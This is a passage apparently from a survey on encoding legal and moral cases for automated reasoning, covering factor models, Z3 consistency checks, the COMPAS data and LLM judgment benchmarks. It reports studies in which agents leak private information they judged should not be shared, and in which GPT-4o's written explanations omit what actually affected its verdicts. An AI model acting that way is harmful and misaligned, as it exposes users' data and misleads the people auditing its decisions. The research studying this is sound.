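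The effect of point of view is much larger. Some of it may be defensible, because a narrator's words can convey attitudes that a neutral account omits. The researchers also adapted the evaluation prompts to the form of the story, which could explain part of the difference. The 55% figure is also less certain, because another model had to translate free-form advice into a verdict, and human readers often disagreed about how to do this.

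Verdicts changed most often in close cases. When a model had originally blamed no one, rewriting the post changed the verdict 54% of the time, compared with 9% when it had blamed only the other party. In one post, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models switched to blaming the narrator.

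This is a problem for any case base whose texts have many authors. An ethics board writes in the third person, while a user asking for advice writes in the first. Encoding doesn't remove the problem, because a model that ascribes factors reads the same text and may respond to the same wording. But the model ascribes factors to each case only once, a person can correct them, and comparing them afterward introduces no further variation.

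Other benchmarks change the people in a case. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) keeps the background and evidence of 500 criminal cases fixed and varies the defendant, who may fit or defy a stereotype. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) puts each version of a case in a separate query, so that one version can't influence the answer to another.

### An appeal with a different defendant or precedent

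Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes. In some versions the defendant had worked for reconciliation after the war, and in others the defendant had ridiculed the tribunal, a difference that the researchers treated as legally irrelevant. The precedent also varied, supporting either upholding the conviction or reversing it.

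GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported doing so, and in about three-quarters when it supported reversal. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The human judges, however, upheld the conviction more often if the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

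The trial judgments averaged 229,000 tokens, too long for GPT-4o, so it received summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran later tested newer models, some of which could read the full documents. The defendant's character had no significant effect in any of the seven tests with summaries. It had a significant effect in four of the eight tests with full documents, though in one of those four the effect was the opposite of its effect on the judges.

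Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed subtle cues about the defendant. This seems unlikely, because those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. GPT-4o also responded to them when Posner and Saran asked it to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. They didn't test any model with both summaries and full documents, so the difference may be due to the models.

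### A privacy norm as a tuple, a story and a task log

An older experiment, *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), varied the amount of detail more directly by writing each of 493 privacy norms in three forms. In one example, John is talking to other companies about a new job, and his AI agent shouldn't tell his manager.

- The *tuple* has five entries: the kind of information (talks about changing jobs), the person it concerns (John), the sender (John), the recipient (his manager) and the means (email).
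- The *story* adds circumstances. The researchers removed words like "private" and "confidential", which would give away the answer.
- The *task log* records what an agent has read in John's calendar and other applications before it writes to the manager.

The models had to say whether sharing the information was acceptable. Weaker models did worse with longer forms. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 94% on tuples to 63% on logs, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 89% to 31%. Stronger models did well on all three forms, and GPT-4 scored 98% on logs. But when GPT-4 had to write the final message, it leaked the information in 26% of cases. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% of the questions about logs correctly but leaked in 38% of cases.

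The amount of detail can't explain this second gap, because the model had the same log in both tasks. The question identified the information and the recipient and asked whether sharing was acceptable, while the other task only asked for a message. Like the question, a tuple picks out the relevant features, which a model working from raw text has to do for itself. But the correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. High accuracy doesn't show that a model can tell forbidden sharing from permitted sharing.

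In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues turned each of 10 norms into five different stories and logs. GPT-4, with instructions to protect privacy, leaked in 7 of the 50 logs. The 7 leaks involved 4 of the norms, so each of these norms had at least one log in which GPT-4 didn't leak. The circumstances seem to have affected its behavior, though chance may also have played a part. Some of the stories gave the recipient a legitimate reason to know, which might justify a different verdict.

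Newer benchmarks have mostly extended the task log. *CI-Work* (2026) simulates workplace tools such as email and calendars, and *Capable but Careless* (2026) has agents operate applications on a screen. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) notes that nearly all such tests still score agents on simulated logs.

In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead built 936 tasks for agents to carry out, partly from PrivacyLens cases. They tested 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's Agent Development Kit. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only tasks in which another agent had leaked. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, so its behavior depended on the software as well as the norm.

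On average, the agents leaked credit card information 17% of the time and personal preferences 85% of the time. They were better at protecting information that is sensitive almost everywhere than information that is sensitive only in some contexts. Guo and colleagues didn't present the same norms as tuples or stories, so we can't tell whether the agents failed to recognize the norms or recognized them and leaked the information anyway.

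### Predicting verdicts from text and from factors

To compare text with factors fairly, researchers would have to give the same predictor the same cases in both forms. Few such tests exist. Gray and colleagues compared different lists of factors for traffic stops, so their scores don't show how well a predictor would have done with the text of the opinions.

In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024), models that read all the stated facts of a case predicted its outcome better than methods that relied on summaries. The summaries may have lost useful information, but the methods also used different kinds of models. A summary is also a poor substitute for a list of factors, since it shortens the text without fixed criteria for what matters in law.

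A case's text can in theory support predictions at least as accurate as those from factors derived from it, but a predictor may miss the relevant facts in a long document or respond to how someone arranged them. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) tested models that had to establish the facts from evidence. The models struggled when the evidence conflicted, and their answers depended partly on its quantity and order.

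Judges write court opinions after reaching a verdict, so a predictor given the whole opinion may pick up the outcome from its phrasing. Using only the section on facts reduces this risk, but the judge also chose which facts to include. So even if full text predicted verdicts better than factors, we couldn't conclude that the model had weighed the facts better.

### Whether written reasons can replace an encoding

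One reply is that a language model can explain its verdict in prose, as courts do. If it names the facts it relied on, an auditor can read the explanation much as they would read a list of factors. But an explanation can replace an encoding only if it mentions what actually affected the verdict.

Posner and Saran's results give reason to doubt that a language model's explanations show what affected its verdicts. When GPT-4o acted as a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its verdicts, but its explanations never mentioned sympathy. In another test, they told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Even so, sympathy had no significant effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared, although 89% of the explanations cited precedent.

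They also asked GPT-4o to predict how five fictional judges with different legal philosophies would decide the appeal, in the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding the conviction. It predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when they told GPT-4o to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to act as a legal realist, for instance, it added policy and justice arguments for the same verdict.

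Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a more reliable explanation or a more stable verdict. Shao and colleagues found that agents sometimes considered privacy in their written thoughts but leaked the information anyway. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models trained to reason at length and found that 19.4% of their verdicts changed, about the same share as when they reordered or moved the instructions for ordinary models. When the written reasoning included a recheck under each of the three sets of instructions, the verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never included one. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so this doesn't mean rechecking does harm.

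The models in these tests are old, and newer ones may give more accurate explanations. Human judges have the same problem, since the federal judges in the original experiment didn't mention sympathy either. But a model is easier to check, because we can run it again with one fact changed. If removing the defendant's remorse changes the verdict, the remorse mattered, even if the model's explanation doesn't mention it.

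Such a check takes many runs, because a model can give different verdicts on the same facts. For example, if removing a fact lowers the chance of a conviction from 90% to 70%, a standard statistical test needs about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone also has to choose which facts to change, which again requires a list of features that might matter.

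Another option is to have the model write down the factors and let a program derive the verdict from them, so that anyone can recheck the comparison. The model can still misread the text or pick factors that fit a verdict it has already reached, but a reader with the full text can look for both errors.

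## What each encoding costs to compute and what can be proved about it

How fast a program can derive verdicts, and what can be proved about them, depends on what the encoding can express. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described this trade-off in *Expressiveness and Tractability in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1987). One of their examples is a small language for describing kinds of things, with phrases like "a person whose children are all doctors". A program can decide whether one description is a special case of another in time that grows with the square of their length. If the language also allows "a person whose adult children are all doctors", the problem becomes co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every input.

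### Finding a forced outcome

Encodings of normative cases have similar differences in cost. The table shows the work needed to compare a new case with *N* stored ones.

| Encoding | What the program does | Most work for *N* cases |
|---|---|---|
| *n* factors | two subset tests per case | *N* × *n* checks |
| *n* dimensions | one comparison per dimension | *N* × *n* comparisons |
| Hierarchy with *k* links | subset tests for each concept | about *N* × *k* checks |
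| Graph with *m* people, objects and events | searches for the best pairing | *N* × *m*! pairings |
| Text | a language model reads both cases | *N* readings |

CATO's 26 factors fit into a 32-bit number, with one bit per factor, so a processor needs only a few instructions for each subset test. Checking all 148 cases takes well under a millisecond. Dimensions take about as long to check, because comparing two numbers is almost as fast as comparing two bits.

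In a hierarchy, the program should store each intermediate conclusion. Suppose a hierarchy has three levels of concepts, with five entries under each concept, and 148 precedents. Settling one concept takes up to 148 × 5 = 740 checks. A program that recomputes each concept every time it is needed could make 740³ checks, or about 405 million. A program that stores its answers settles each of the 31 concepts once, which takes at most 31 × 740 = 22,940 checks.

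Concepts that the precedents leave open are harder to handle. If a court may decide either way about a defendant's flight risk, a precedent about bail may bind after one finding but not after the other. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) therefore makes forced outcomes conditional on intermediate findings that a court could reach from the facts. With 10 open concepts, there may be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of findings to consider.

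The time it takes to search a graph for a pattern depends mainly on the size of the pattern. To find out whether a case with 20 people, objects and events contains a pattern with three roles, a program needs to try at most 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 assignments. Matching two complete cases of that size takes far more work, which is why programs like SIROCCO use filters.

If cases are kept as text, a language model has to read the precedents to compare a new case with them. For 148 precedents as long as the trial judgments in Posner and Saran's experiment, which averaged 229,000 tokens, that would mean reading about 34 million tokens. Cheaper models reduce the expense. But without a definition of when one text is at least as strong as another, a designer can test the model's verdicts on many cases but can't prove which outcomes the precedents require.

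### Questions about every possible case

A program can check whether a case base contradicts itself by comparing every win for one side with every win for the other. CATO's 148 cases give at most 74 × 74 = 5,476 such pairs. A set of 100,000 cases gives up to 2.5 billion, which is still feasible to compare.

It is harder to find out whether the case base has a *gap*, a possible case for which it forces no outcome. Each precedent has a list of relevant ways a case could differ from it, and a gap must have at least one difference from every list. Logicians call this problem monotone satisfiability, and it is NP-complete. When the precedents don't contradict each other, an algorithm that Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published in 1996 solves it in slightly more than polynomial time.

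Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, also study programs that sort cases by yes-or-no features, but more generally. In their logic, the formula [*X*]φ means that φ stays true however the features outside *X* change. In their example, Alice has a job and rents an apartment in the city center. A bank's program rejects her loan application because it accepts only employed people who are male or own property. If *X* consists of gender and home ownership, her rejection stands whatever we change about her job and address. Changing only her gender would get the application accepted, which reveals the program's bias.

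One measure of this logic's difficulty is how long it takes to decide whether any classifier could make a given formula true. This takes polynomial time when the set of features is fixed and finite, but the problem is NEXPTIME-complete when the supply of features is unlimited, so it can take exponential time even for a machine that always guesses right. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) has similar results for an observer who doesn't know which classifier is in use, although it gives NEXPTIME only as an upper bound.

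The word "polynomial" is misleading here because the time is polynomial in the length of the formula only when the number of features is held constant. Six factors allow 64 fact situations. If a classifier can answer "plaintiff", "defendant" or "open" for each, there are 3⁶⁴ possible classifiers, or about 3 × 10³⁰.

In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) translate factor-based precedents into this logic. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier satisfies its translation and two further formulas. The first formula requires every combination of factors to be possible, and the second requires a verdict to stay the same when the case for it gets stronger. Written out for CATO's 26 factors, the first has 67 million parts and the second about 5 trillion (2 × 3²⁶), so comparing 5,476 pairs of cases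 is a much better way to check consistency. The translation is more useful for questions that pairwise comparison can't answer, such as which features explain a verdict.

### Turning precedents into formulas

Van Woerkom used a general-purpose solver, Z3, to look for contradictions and gaps. Z3 takes a formula made of comparisons joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). It searches for values that make the formula true, or proves that none exist. Each precedent becomes a formula that describes the cases it binds. Under the result model, Prakken's two trade-secret precedents become:

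- *P*, where the plaintiff must win: deception ∧ security measures ∧ ¬reverse-engineerable
- *D*, where the defendant must win: obtainable elsewhere ∧ disclosed ∧ ¬deception ∧ ¬security measures

With more precedents, *P* would contain one such description for each plaintiff's win, joined by "or", and *D* would contain one for each defendant's win. A designer can then ask the solver three things:

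1. *Do the precedents force a win for the plaintiff in a new case?* The solver combines *P* with the facts of the case. If the result can be true, the plaintiff must win. Prakken's new case has no deception, so *P* is false.
2. *Does the case base contradict itself?* It does if *P* ∧ *D* can be true. Here that would require deception to be both present and absent, so the case base is consistent.
3. *Does it settle every possible case?* It does unless ¬(*P* ∨ *D*) can be true. Any values that the solver finds describe a gap, and Prakken's new case is one.

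For dimensions, the formulas contain comparisons between numbers. One of van Woerkom's tests used 907 combinations of age and prior offenses from data on people arrested in Florida. A simple rule decided which of them to label as likely to reoffend: everyone aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three. The formula for the people whom the precedents force into the "unlikely" group is

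(age ≥ 24 ∧ priors ≤ 3) ∨ (age ≥ 21 ∧ priors ≤ 1).

This matches the rule for every possible combination, including those missing from the data. But the other group has gaps. Its oldest landmark cases are a 68-year-old with four prior offenses and a 75-year-old with five, so the precedents don't settle the case of an 80-year-old with four. If ages have no upper limit, someone can always be older than everyone in the precedents. Van Woerkom therefore combined all ages from 100 up into one value. Adding one case, a person of that age with four prior offenses, closed every gap.

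Another test used a model of Dutch tort law, which determines when someone must repair damage they caused. The case base contains all 1,024 situations that ten yes-or-no features allow, but it forces both outcomes in 14 of them. One feature, violation of a statute, has no fixed side. A violation can create a duty to repair the damage, but it can also defeat the claim if the statute wasn't meant to prevent that kind of damage.

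A program could go through 1,024 situations one at a time, but this isn't practical for van Woerkom's largest set, which concerns an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in the hospital. Its 12 features include age, savings and distance, and they allow about 52 billion situations even if all amounts are whole numbers. The set has 99,988 cases, so the formula has about 12 × 99,988 ≈ 1.2 million comparisons. Z3 can handle formulas of this size.

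A case base without gaps may still be useless. Z3 proved that a four-feature version of the welfare set settles every situation, but always by forcing a denial. Distance counts for a claim if the spouse is an outpatient and against it if the spouse stays in the hospital. The model can only count distance in one direction, so a single denied claim appears at least as strong as every approved one.

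Z3 can also help to fill gaps. Van Woerkom removed the features without a fixed side, used Z3 to find a gap, decided that case by the benefit's rule, added it to the case base and repeated the search. The final case base had no gaps or contradictions, and only 19 landmark cases. Outside such experiments there is usually no rule to consult, but a designer could ask a panel to decide each case Z3 finds before searching for the next.

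Some contradictions in law don't need repair, because courts have ways of resolving them. In common-law systems, the more recent decision of the higher court generally prevails. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* adds dates and court ranks to Liu and Lorini's logic to express this principle. The paper provides a foundation for verifying legal classifiers but no verification algorithm yet.

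### Missing facts that can't change the outcome

In practice, some facts of a new case are often unknown, and finding them out takes time. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, call a case *stable* if every way of filling in the missing facts leads to the same result. They illustrate this with online shops that may be fraudulent:

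| Shop | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 10 | honest |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 5 | fraudulent |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 | fraudulent |

Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, a terms page and four complaints, and nobody has tested its payment options. Shop 1 was judged honest despite a fake option and more complaints, so the new shop must also count as honest whatever a test would show, and an investigator can skip the test.

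Another shop has no trustmark and six complaints, and its terms page and payment options are unknown. If a payment option is fake, shop 3 forces a verdict of fraud. If none is fake, the precedents leave the case open. The terms page makes no difference, so only the payment options are worth checking.

With 20 unknown yes-or-no features, there are about a million ways to fill in the facts. Odekerken and colleagues show that checking stability is hard in general but takes polynomial time under a particular assumption. If we can rank every feature's possible values from worst to best for each side, we need only one pass through the case base instead of a million. To check whether a shop must count as honest, we give every unknown feature its worst value for honesty. If the precedents still force that verdict, they also force it for every better combination. If they don't, the worst combination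 is a counterexample.

*Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* extends the approach to precedents with missing facts. Both versions are meant to support a human decision-maker. Odekerken and colleagues assume the case base is consistent and consider this reasonable because users control what goes into it.

This work comes from a collaboration with the Dutch police. In *Arguing with incomplete information*, Odekerken (2024) explains that police take fraudulent shops offline and may put honest ones on a list of trustworthy shops, so mistakes in either direction are serious. No legal rule defines a fraudulent shop, and analysts rely on their experience with earlier ones. Odekerken and colleagues implemented a simplified version of the precedent model for this task.

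The police also use stability checks for fraud complaints, but with rules instead of precedents. Odekerken, Borg and Bex, in *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*, put the number of complaints about online trade at 40,000 a year. The police have used the intake tool since September 2019, according to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*. The tool extracts basic facts from the complaint, asks the person to confirm them and asks further questions only if the answers could matter. People can ignore its advice, and the police process every complaint they file.

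Exact stability checks can be slow for rules too. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster method used in three case studies at the Dutch police. The method sometimes misses a stable case but never classifies an unstable case as stable. An intake tool that relies on it may therefore ask an unnecessary question, but it won't stop too early.

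### What a proof leaves out

All these proofs are about the encoding, and they can't show that it describes the situation correctly. Suppose a household robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. Its designers prove that whenever the proposition "user is dressed" is set to false, the robot leaves the curtains closed. One morning the robot's camera mistakes a towel for clothing and sets the proposition to true. The robot opens the curtains, and the proof is still correct because it only covers cases where the proposition is set to false.

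The designers' proof covers every code *c*, but the user cares about every situation *s*, and the robot only has *f*(*s*). The guarantee carries over to situations only if *f* never marks an undressed user as dressed. If the camera makes this mistake 2% of the time and an undressed user asks for the curtains 200 times a year, we should expect four violations a year, even though the proof is valid.

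A better camera would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't settle whether a bathrobe counts as being dressed. That is a question of factor ascription, and someone has to answer it before anyone can measure the camera's accuracy. The proposition may also become out of date if the user starts changing clothes after the image is taken.

Stability checks offer a partial remedy. Odekerken and colleagues discuss a program that searches a shop's website for a terms page and may overlook it. Instead of treating a failed search as proof that the page doesn't exist, they can record both "yes" and "no" as possible values. A robot could do the same when a camera reading is uncertain. It can go ahead if the user asks for tea, because the missing fact doesn't affect that request, but it should ask first if the user asks for the curtains, because there the fact matters. This helps only if the robot can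 detect which readings are uncertain. If it mistakes a towel for a shirt with high confidence, it will record only the wrong value, and the stability check won't detect the error.

### Agents that learn reasons from correction

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for artificial agents to learn moral reasons from experience, so that designers don't have to write them all down. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for reaching its goals. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. People sometimes fall into the water, and the agent can also knock them off the bridge.

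The agent has a set of ranked rules, based on Horty's logic of defaults. It might learn rules such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, wait". At each step, the agent finds the rules that apply, resolves conflicts by rank and blocks every action that doesn't fit the resulting obligations. It then chooses among the remaining actions to pursue its goal.

The agent learns its rules and their ranking from corrections. Suppose it has learned to rescue anyone who is drowning and to wait when someone blocks the bridge, but not which rule ranks higher. When both apply, it picks one at random and happens to wait. A "moral judge" then tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent ranks the rescue rule above the one it followed. If it didn't already have the rescue rule, it would add it first. The next time both rules apply,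 it attempts the rescue. Each correction resembles a precedent in the reason model because it contains a situation, a verdict and a reason for the verdict.

A labeling function supplies the morally relevant facts in every situation, so the agent doesn't learn to recognize, for example, that someone is drowning. The agent also receives in advance a list of first steps that would count as carrying out each obligation. Baum and colleagues leave learning these steps for future work.

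Correcting the agent can't repair a missing label. If someone is drowning but the label is absent, the rescue rule doesn't apply and the agent carries on with its delivery. A human judge may notice and object, but the agent already has the rule the judge would teach it. An automated judge of the kind Baum and colleagues describe wouldn't object, because it reads the same labels as the agent.

A false label can teach an agent the wrong moral priorities. Suppose the labeling function mislabels a floating log as a drowning person while someone is standing on the bridge. The agent, which hasn't ranked its rules yet, attempts a rescue and knocks that person off. The judge says that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The agent now ranks waiting above rescuing, so it will wait the next time a real person is drowning.

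Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version of such an agent and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. Separate components keep it from pushing people off the bridge and train it to carry out rescues. The agent learned its reasons from an automated judge and acted on the resulting obligations. Dargasz argues that what it learns also applies in other settings with the same morally relevant facts. The rules do transfer, but the agent may also treat different situations alike because they have the same labels.

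### Richer logics and proof assistants

The label "someone is drowning" is the same whether one person is drowning or five. A more detailed encoding lets us write "rescue each person in the water, unless doing so would push someone else in". If there are never more than four people, a program can replace the exception with 12 propositions, one for each ordered pair, and pass the result to a solver. This translation is impossible if the number of people has no limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "every" and "some"), whether it is valid.

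*Proof assistants* can handle such statements. A person writes definitions and a proof, and the program checks every step. Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre use one called Isabelle/HOL in LogiKEy, their framework for ethical and legal reasoning. Isabelle's logic is expressive enough to define other logics inside it, including logics of obligation. An encoding can therefore keep relations, nested acts and exceptions that a list of factors would drop. Benzmüller, David Fuenmayor and Bertram Lomfeld used LogiKEy to encode *Pierson v. Post*, the dispute over the fox, together with the legal values behind the ruling.

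Proof assistants are less automatic than solvers. Isabelle can call other provers, including Z3, and search for small counterexamples, but these tools often fail on harder statements, and a person or a language model then has to find the missing steps. Z3 needs no such help with van Woerkom's comparisons between features and fixed values.

Z3 and proof assistants are also suited to different claims. Z3 can prove that a particular case base has no contradictions, but someone has to run it again after every new decision. With a proof assistant, we could check Prakken's theorem about relevant differences once, for any number of factors and precedents. The everyday program could then keep using its fast subset tests. Both kinds of proof depend on the labels, so neither would have prevented the curtains from being opened.

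## Testing an encoding against decided cases and revising it

Past verdicts provide some evidence about whether an encoding suits the cases, which proofs can't settle. A designer can encode a set of decided cases and measure their consistency (how many of them no other case contradicts) and their coverage (how many possible new cases they settle). A finer encoding removes contradictions but lowers coverage, because fewer precedents bind new cases.

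Suppose the panel that ruled on Rosa's fall has since ruled on three more:

| Person | Severity (0 to 10) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2 | the robot may keep the fall private |
| Walter | 4 | the robot may keep the fall private |
| Inez | 5 | the robot must report the fall |
| Otto | 8 | the robot must report the fall |

Greater severity favors reporting. Under the result model, Walter's case forces privacy for severities 0 to 4, and Inez's forces reporting for 5 to 10. All four cases are consistent, and they settle all eleven values.

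Now suppose the designer bins the scale into minor (0–3), moderate (4–6) and serious (7–10). Walter and Inez both had moderate falls, so their cases contradict each other, and consistency drops to 50%. Every new case still has at least one forced outcome, but moderate cases have two that conflict.

The designer could remove the contradiction by adding the person's identity as an unordered feature, which means that no value favors either side more than another value does. A precedent then binds only in later cases about the same person. Consistency returns to 100%, but the precedents settle no case about a new person. If the robot company has 100 clients, the encoding allows 300 codes, and the four cases settle six of them, or 2%.

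Two bins, 0–4 and 5–10, would have worked as well as the full scale. The boundaries caused the trouble, not the number of bins.

### Why binning never raises consistency

Van Woerkom proves that binning the inputs of a case base never raises its consistency. Let *b*(*v*) be the bin that contains the value *v*. Bins are consecutive ranges, so they keep the order of the values: if *v* ≤ₛ *w*, then *b*(*v*) ≤ₛ *b*(*w*). Suppose side *s* won case *X* and lost case *Y*, and the two contradict each other. Then *Y* is at least as strong for *s* as *X*, which means that

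*X*(*d*) ≤ₛ *Y*(*d*) for every dimension *d*.

After binning, *b*(*X*(*d*)) ≤ₛ *b*(*Y*(*d*)) also holds for every dimension, so the contradiction remains. The number of contradicted cases therefore can't fall. New contradictions can appear, because values that used to differ may now be equal, as happened with Walter and Inez. The full proof extends this to hierarchies, one layer at a time. Deleting a feature is the extreme case of binning, in which all its values share one bin.

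By the same argument, any new case that the precedents settled before binning remains settled, so binning can raise coverage but not lower it. If the panel had decided only Rosa's and Otto's cases, the full scale would settle severities 0–2 and 8–10, or 6 of the 11 values. The three bins would settle 8, adding severities 3 and 7, with verdicts that no panel has considered.

The theorem holds only if every case goes through the same bins, the verdicts stay as they are, and duplicates stay in the count. Binning the verdicts can raise consistency. If a judge gives a risk score of 8 to one defendant and 7 to another with a worse record, the contradiction disappears once both scores become "high". If consistency rises after a designer bins the inputs, one of these conditions must have failed, and it is worth finding out which.

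### Real reoffending data

COMPAS is a commercial program that US justice agencies use to assess defendants. The news organization ProPublica published data on people COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, including whether they reoffended within two years. Van Woerkom encoded 5,873 cases by age, sex, type of charge, days in jail, days in custody and number of prior offenses. The case base was only 8% consistent when the two verdicts were "reoffended" and "did not reoffend".

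A few outlying cases caused much of the inconsistency. One was a 23-year-old man with a felony charge, 11 prior offenses and 70 days in jail, who did not reoffend. Another was a 49-year-old woman with a misdemeanor charge, no prior offenses and no time in jail, who did. Under the result model, nobody with a milder record than the man's should reoffend, and everybody with a worse record than the woman's should. The man's case contradicts those of 1,765 people who reoffended, and the woman's contradicts those of 2,296 people who did not. Together, the two cases contradict 4,061 of the 5,400 inconsistent cases, or 75%.

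A single typing error could have a similar effect. Suppose a panel kept 50 falls private, all of severity 4 or less, and had 50 others reported, all of severity above 4. If somebody then enters another reported fall with severity 0 instead of 10, that entry contradicts all 50 private cases, and consistency drops from 100% to just under 50%.

A second useful measure is the smallest number of cases a designer would have to delete to remove every contradiction. In this example, that number is one. Standard matching algorithms can find it quickly because contradictions occur only between cases with opposite verdicts. It is also a version of the error floor, since any system that respects the directions of the features must get at least that many decided cases wrong.

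A low consistency score can mean that the encoding is poor, or that whatever produced the verdicts doesn't treat stronger cases at least as favorably as weaker ones. The 8% figure therefore doesn't show that the six features are a poor basis for judging risk. Reoffending isn't a decision, and as van Woerkom points out, an elderly woman's new offense sets no precedent for anyone else. To check this, he kept only age and prior offenses, which gave a consistency of 4%. With the same two features, consistency rose to 100% when he replaced the actual outcomes with the verdicts of the simple rule from his test with Z3.

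### Risk scores and a missing feature

The scores that COMPAS assigns should fit the model better, because a program calculates them from a person's answers and record. Its developers have said that they use regression. A regression model computes a weighted sum of the features,

β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ,

and may then pass the sum through a function that always rises or always falls. Van Woerkom proves that the scores of such a model are always fully consistent, as long as each feature's direction matches the sign of its weight. If one person has at least as high a value as another on every feature with a positive weight, and at most as high a value on every feature with a negative weight, the first person's sum can't be lower.

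But the raw COMPAS scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court were all 0% consistent, meaning that every person's score conflicts with at least one other. These conflicts may be small. Raw scores have decimals, so the scores of two people with identical recorded features conflict even if they are 0.11 and 0.12.

One possible explanation is that the assumed directions are wrong, but van Woerkom considers this unlikely because most of the features describe a person's criminal history. Other researchers have argued that the scores depend on age in a nonlinear way. Van Woerkom thinks the most likely cause is that the data lack some of the features COMPAS used. In his example, a 25-year-old woman with three prior offenses gets a score of 7, and a 20-year-old man with three gets a 3. These scores look contradictory because COMPAS seems to treat youth and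 being male as signs of higher risk. The scores would be consistent if the woman had a serious drug problem and the man had a milder one.

This explanation has some independent support, since a published account of COMPAS lists a drug-problem score among its inputs and the data don't include that score. Without such support, it would be too easy to blame a missing feature.

### When binning seemed to help

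COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores. Users usually see these scores as deciles from 1 to 10, which rank a person against a reference population called a *norm group*. In about 12,000 records, van Woerkom found that the supervision levels were 81% consistent with the raw scores and 100% consistent with the deciles. The difference is surprising because deciles look like bins of the raw scores, so using them as inputs shouldn't raise consistency.

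Two defendants show what went wrong:

| | Failure to appear | General reoffending | Violent reoffending | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant, raw scores | 21 | 0.14 | −0.95 | 3 |
| Second defendant, raw scores | 19 | 0.11 | −1.21 | 4 |
| First defendant, deciles | 3 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Second defendant, deciles | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The second defendant has lower raw scores on all three scales but a higher supervision level, which is a contradiction. Encoding the scores as deciles removes the contradiction because the second defendant ranks higher for general reoffending. No single set of bins could put 0.11 in a higher decile than 0.14, so COMPAS must have ranked the two defendants against different norm groups.

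The company doesn't publish its norm groups, so van Woerkom reconstructed them. He built a graph with a node for each assessment and linked two nodes whenever the same conversion couldn't have produced both deciles. An algorithm then colored the graph so that linked nodes had different colors, and each color stood for a norm group. It found three groups for general reoffending, three for failure to appear and one for violent reoffending. Some of the groups were more than 99.5% male, although sex was not an input to the algorithm.

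The theorem still holds, because it applies only when every case uses the same bins, and these cases did not. The apparent breach also revealed that many studies, including ProPublica's original analysis, had wrongly compared deciles as if they were all on the same scale. A manual for the New York version of COMPAS explains how the program computes supervision levels. The Florida levels match that description, which may be why they fit the deciles perfectly.

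### Features that point both ways

A model also needs the right direction for each feature. Van Woerkom compared two statistical ways of choosing directions on data about customers of a fictional phone company. With the same features, consistency was 59% when the directions came from each feature's correlation with the outcome, and 96% when they came from the weights in a logistic regression. Correlation works badly for categories such as race. A rare category always gets a value close to zero, so its place in the order depends partly on how common the category is.

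Neither method works for a feature with no fixed direction, such as distance from the hospital in the artificial welfare-benefit data. Correlation gave distance a coefficient of 0.001 and regression gave it −0.01, so the two methods assigned it opposite directions. Consistency was 71% with one and 49% with the other, and the difference was essentially due to chance.

Van Woerkom then removed distance, type of patient (inpatient or outpatient) and sex, which affects the pension age. He also relabeled the cases by a simpler rule that didn't use these features, and consistency rose to 100%. This confirms the diagnosis, but a designer working with real court verdicts couldn't use the same repair, because it means changing verdicts to suit the encoding. The simpler rule approves some claims that the original rule rejected because the hospital was at the wrong distance.

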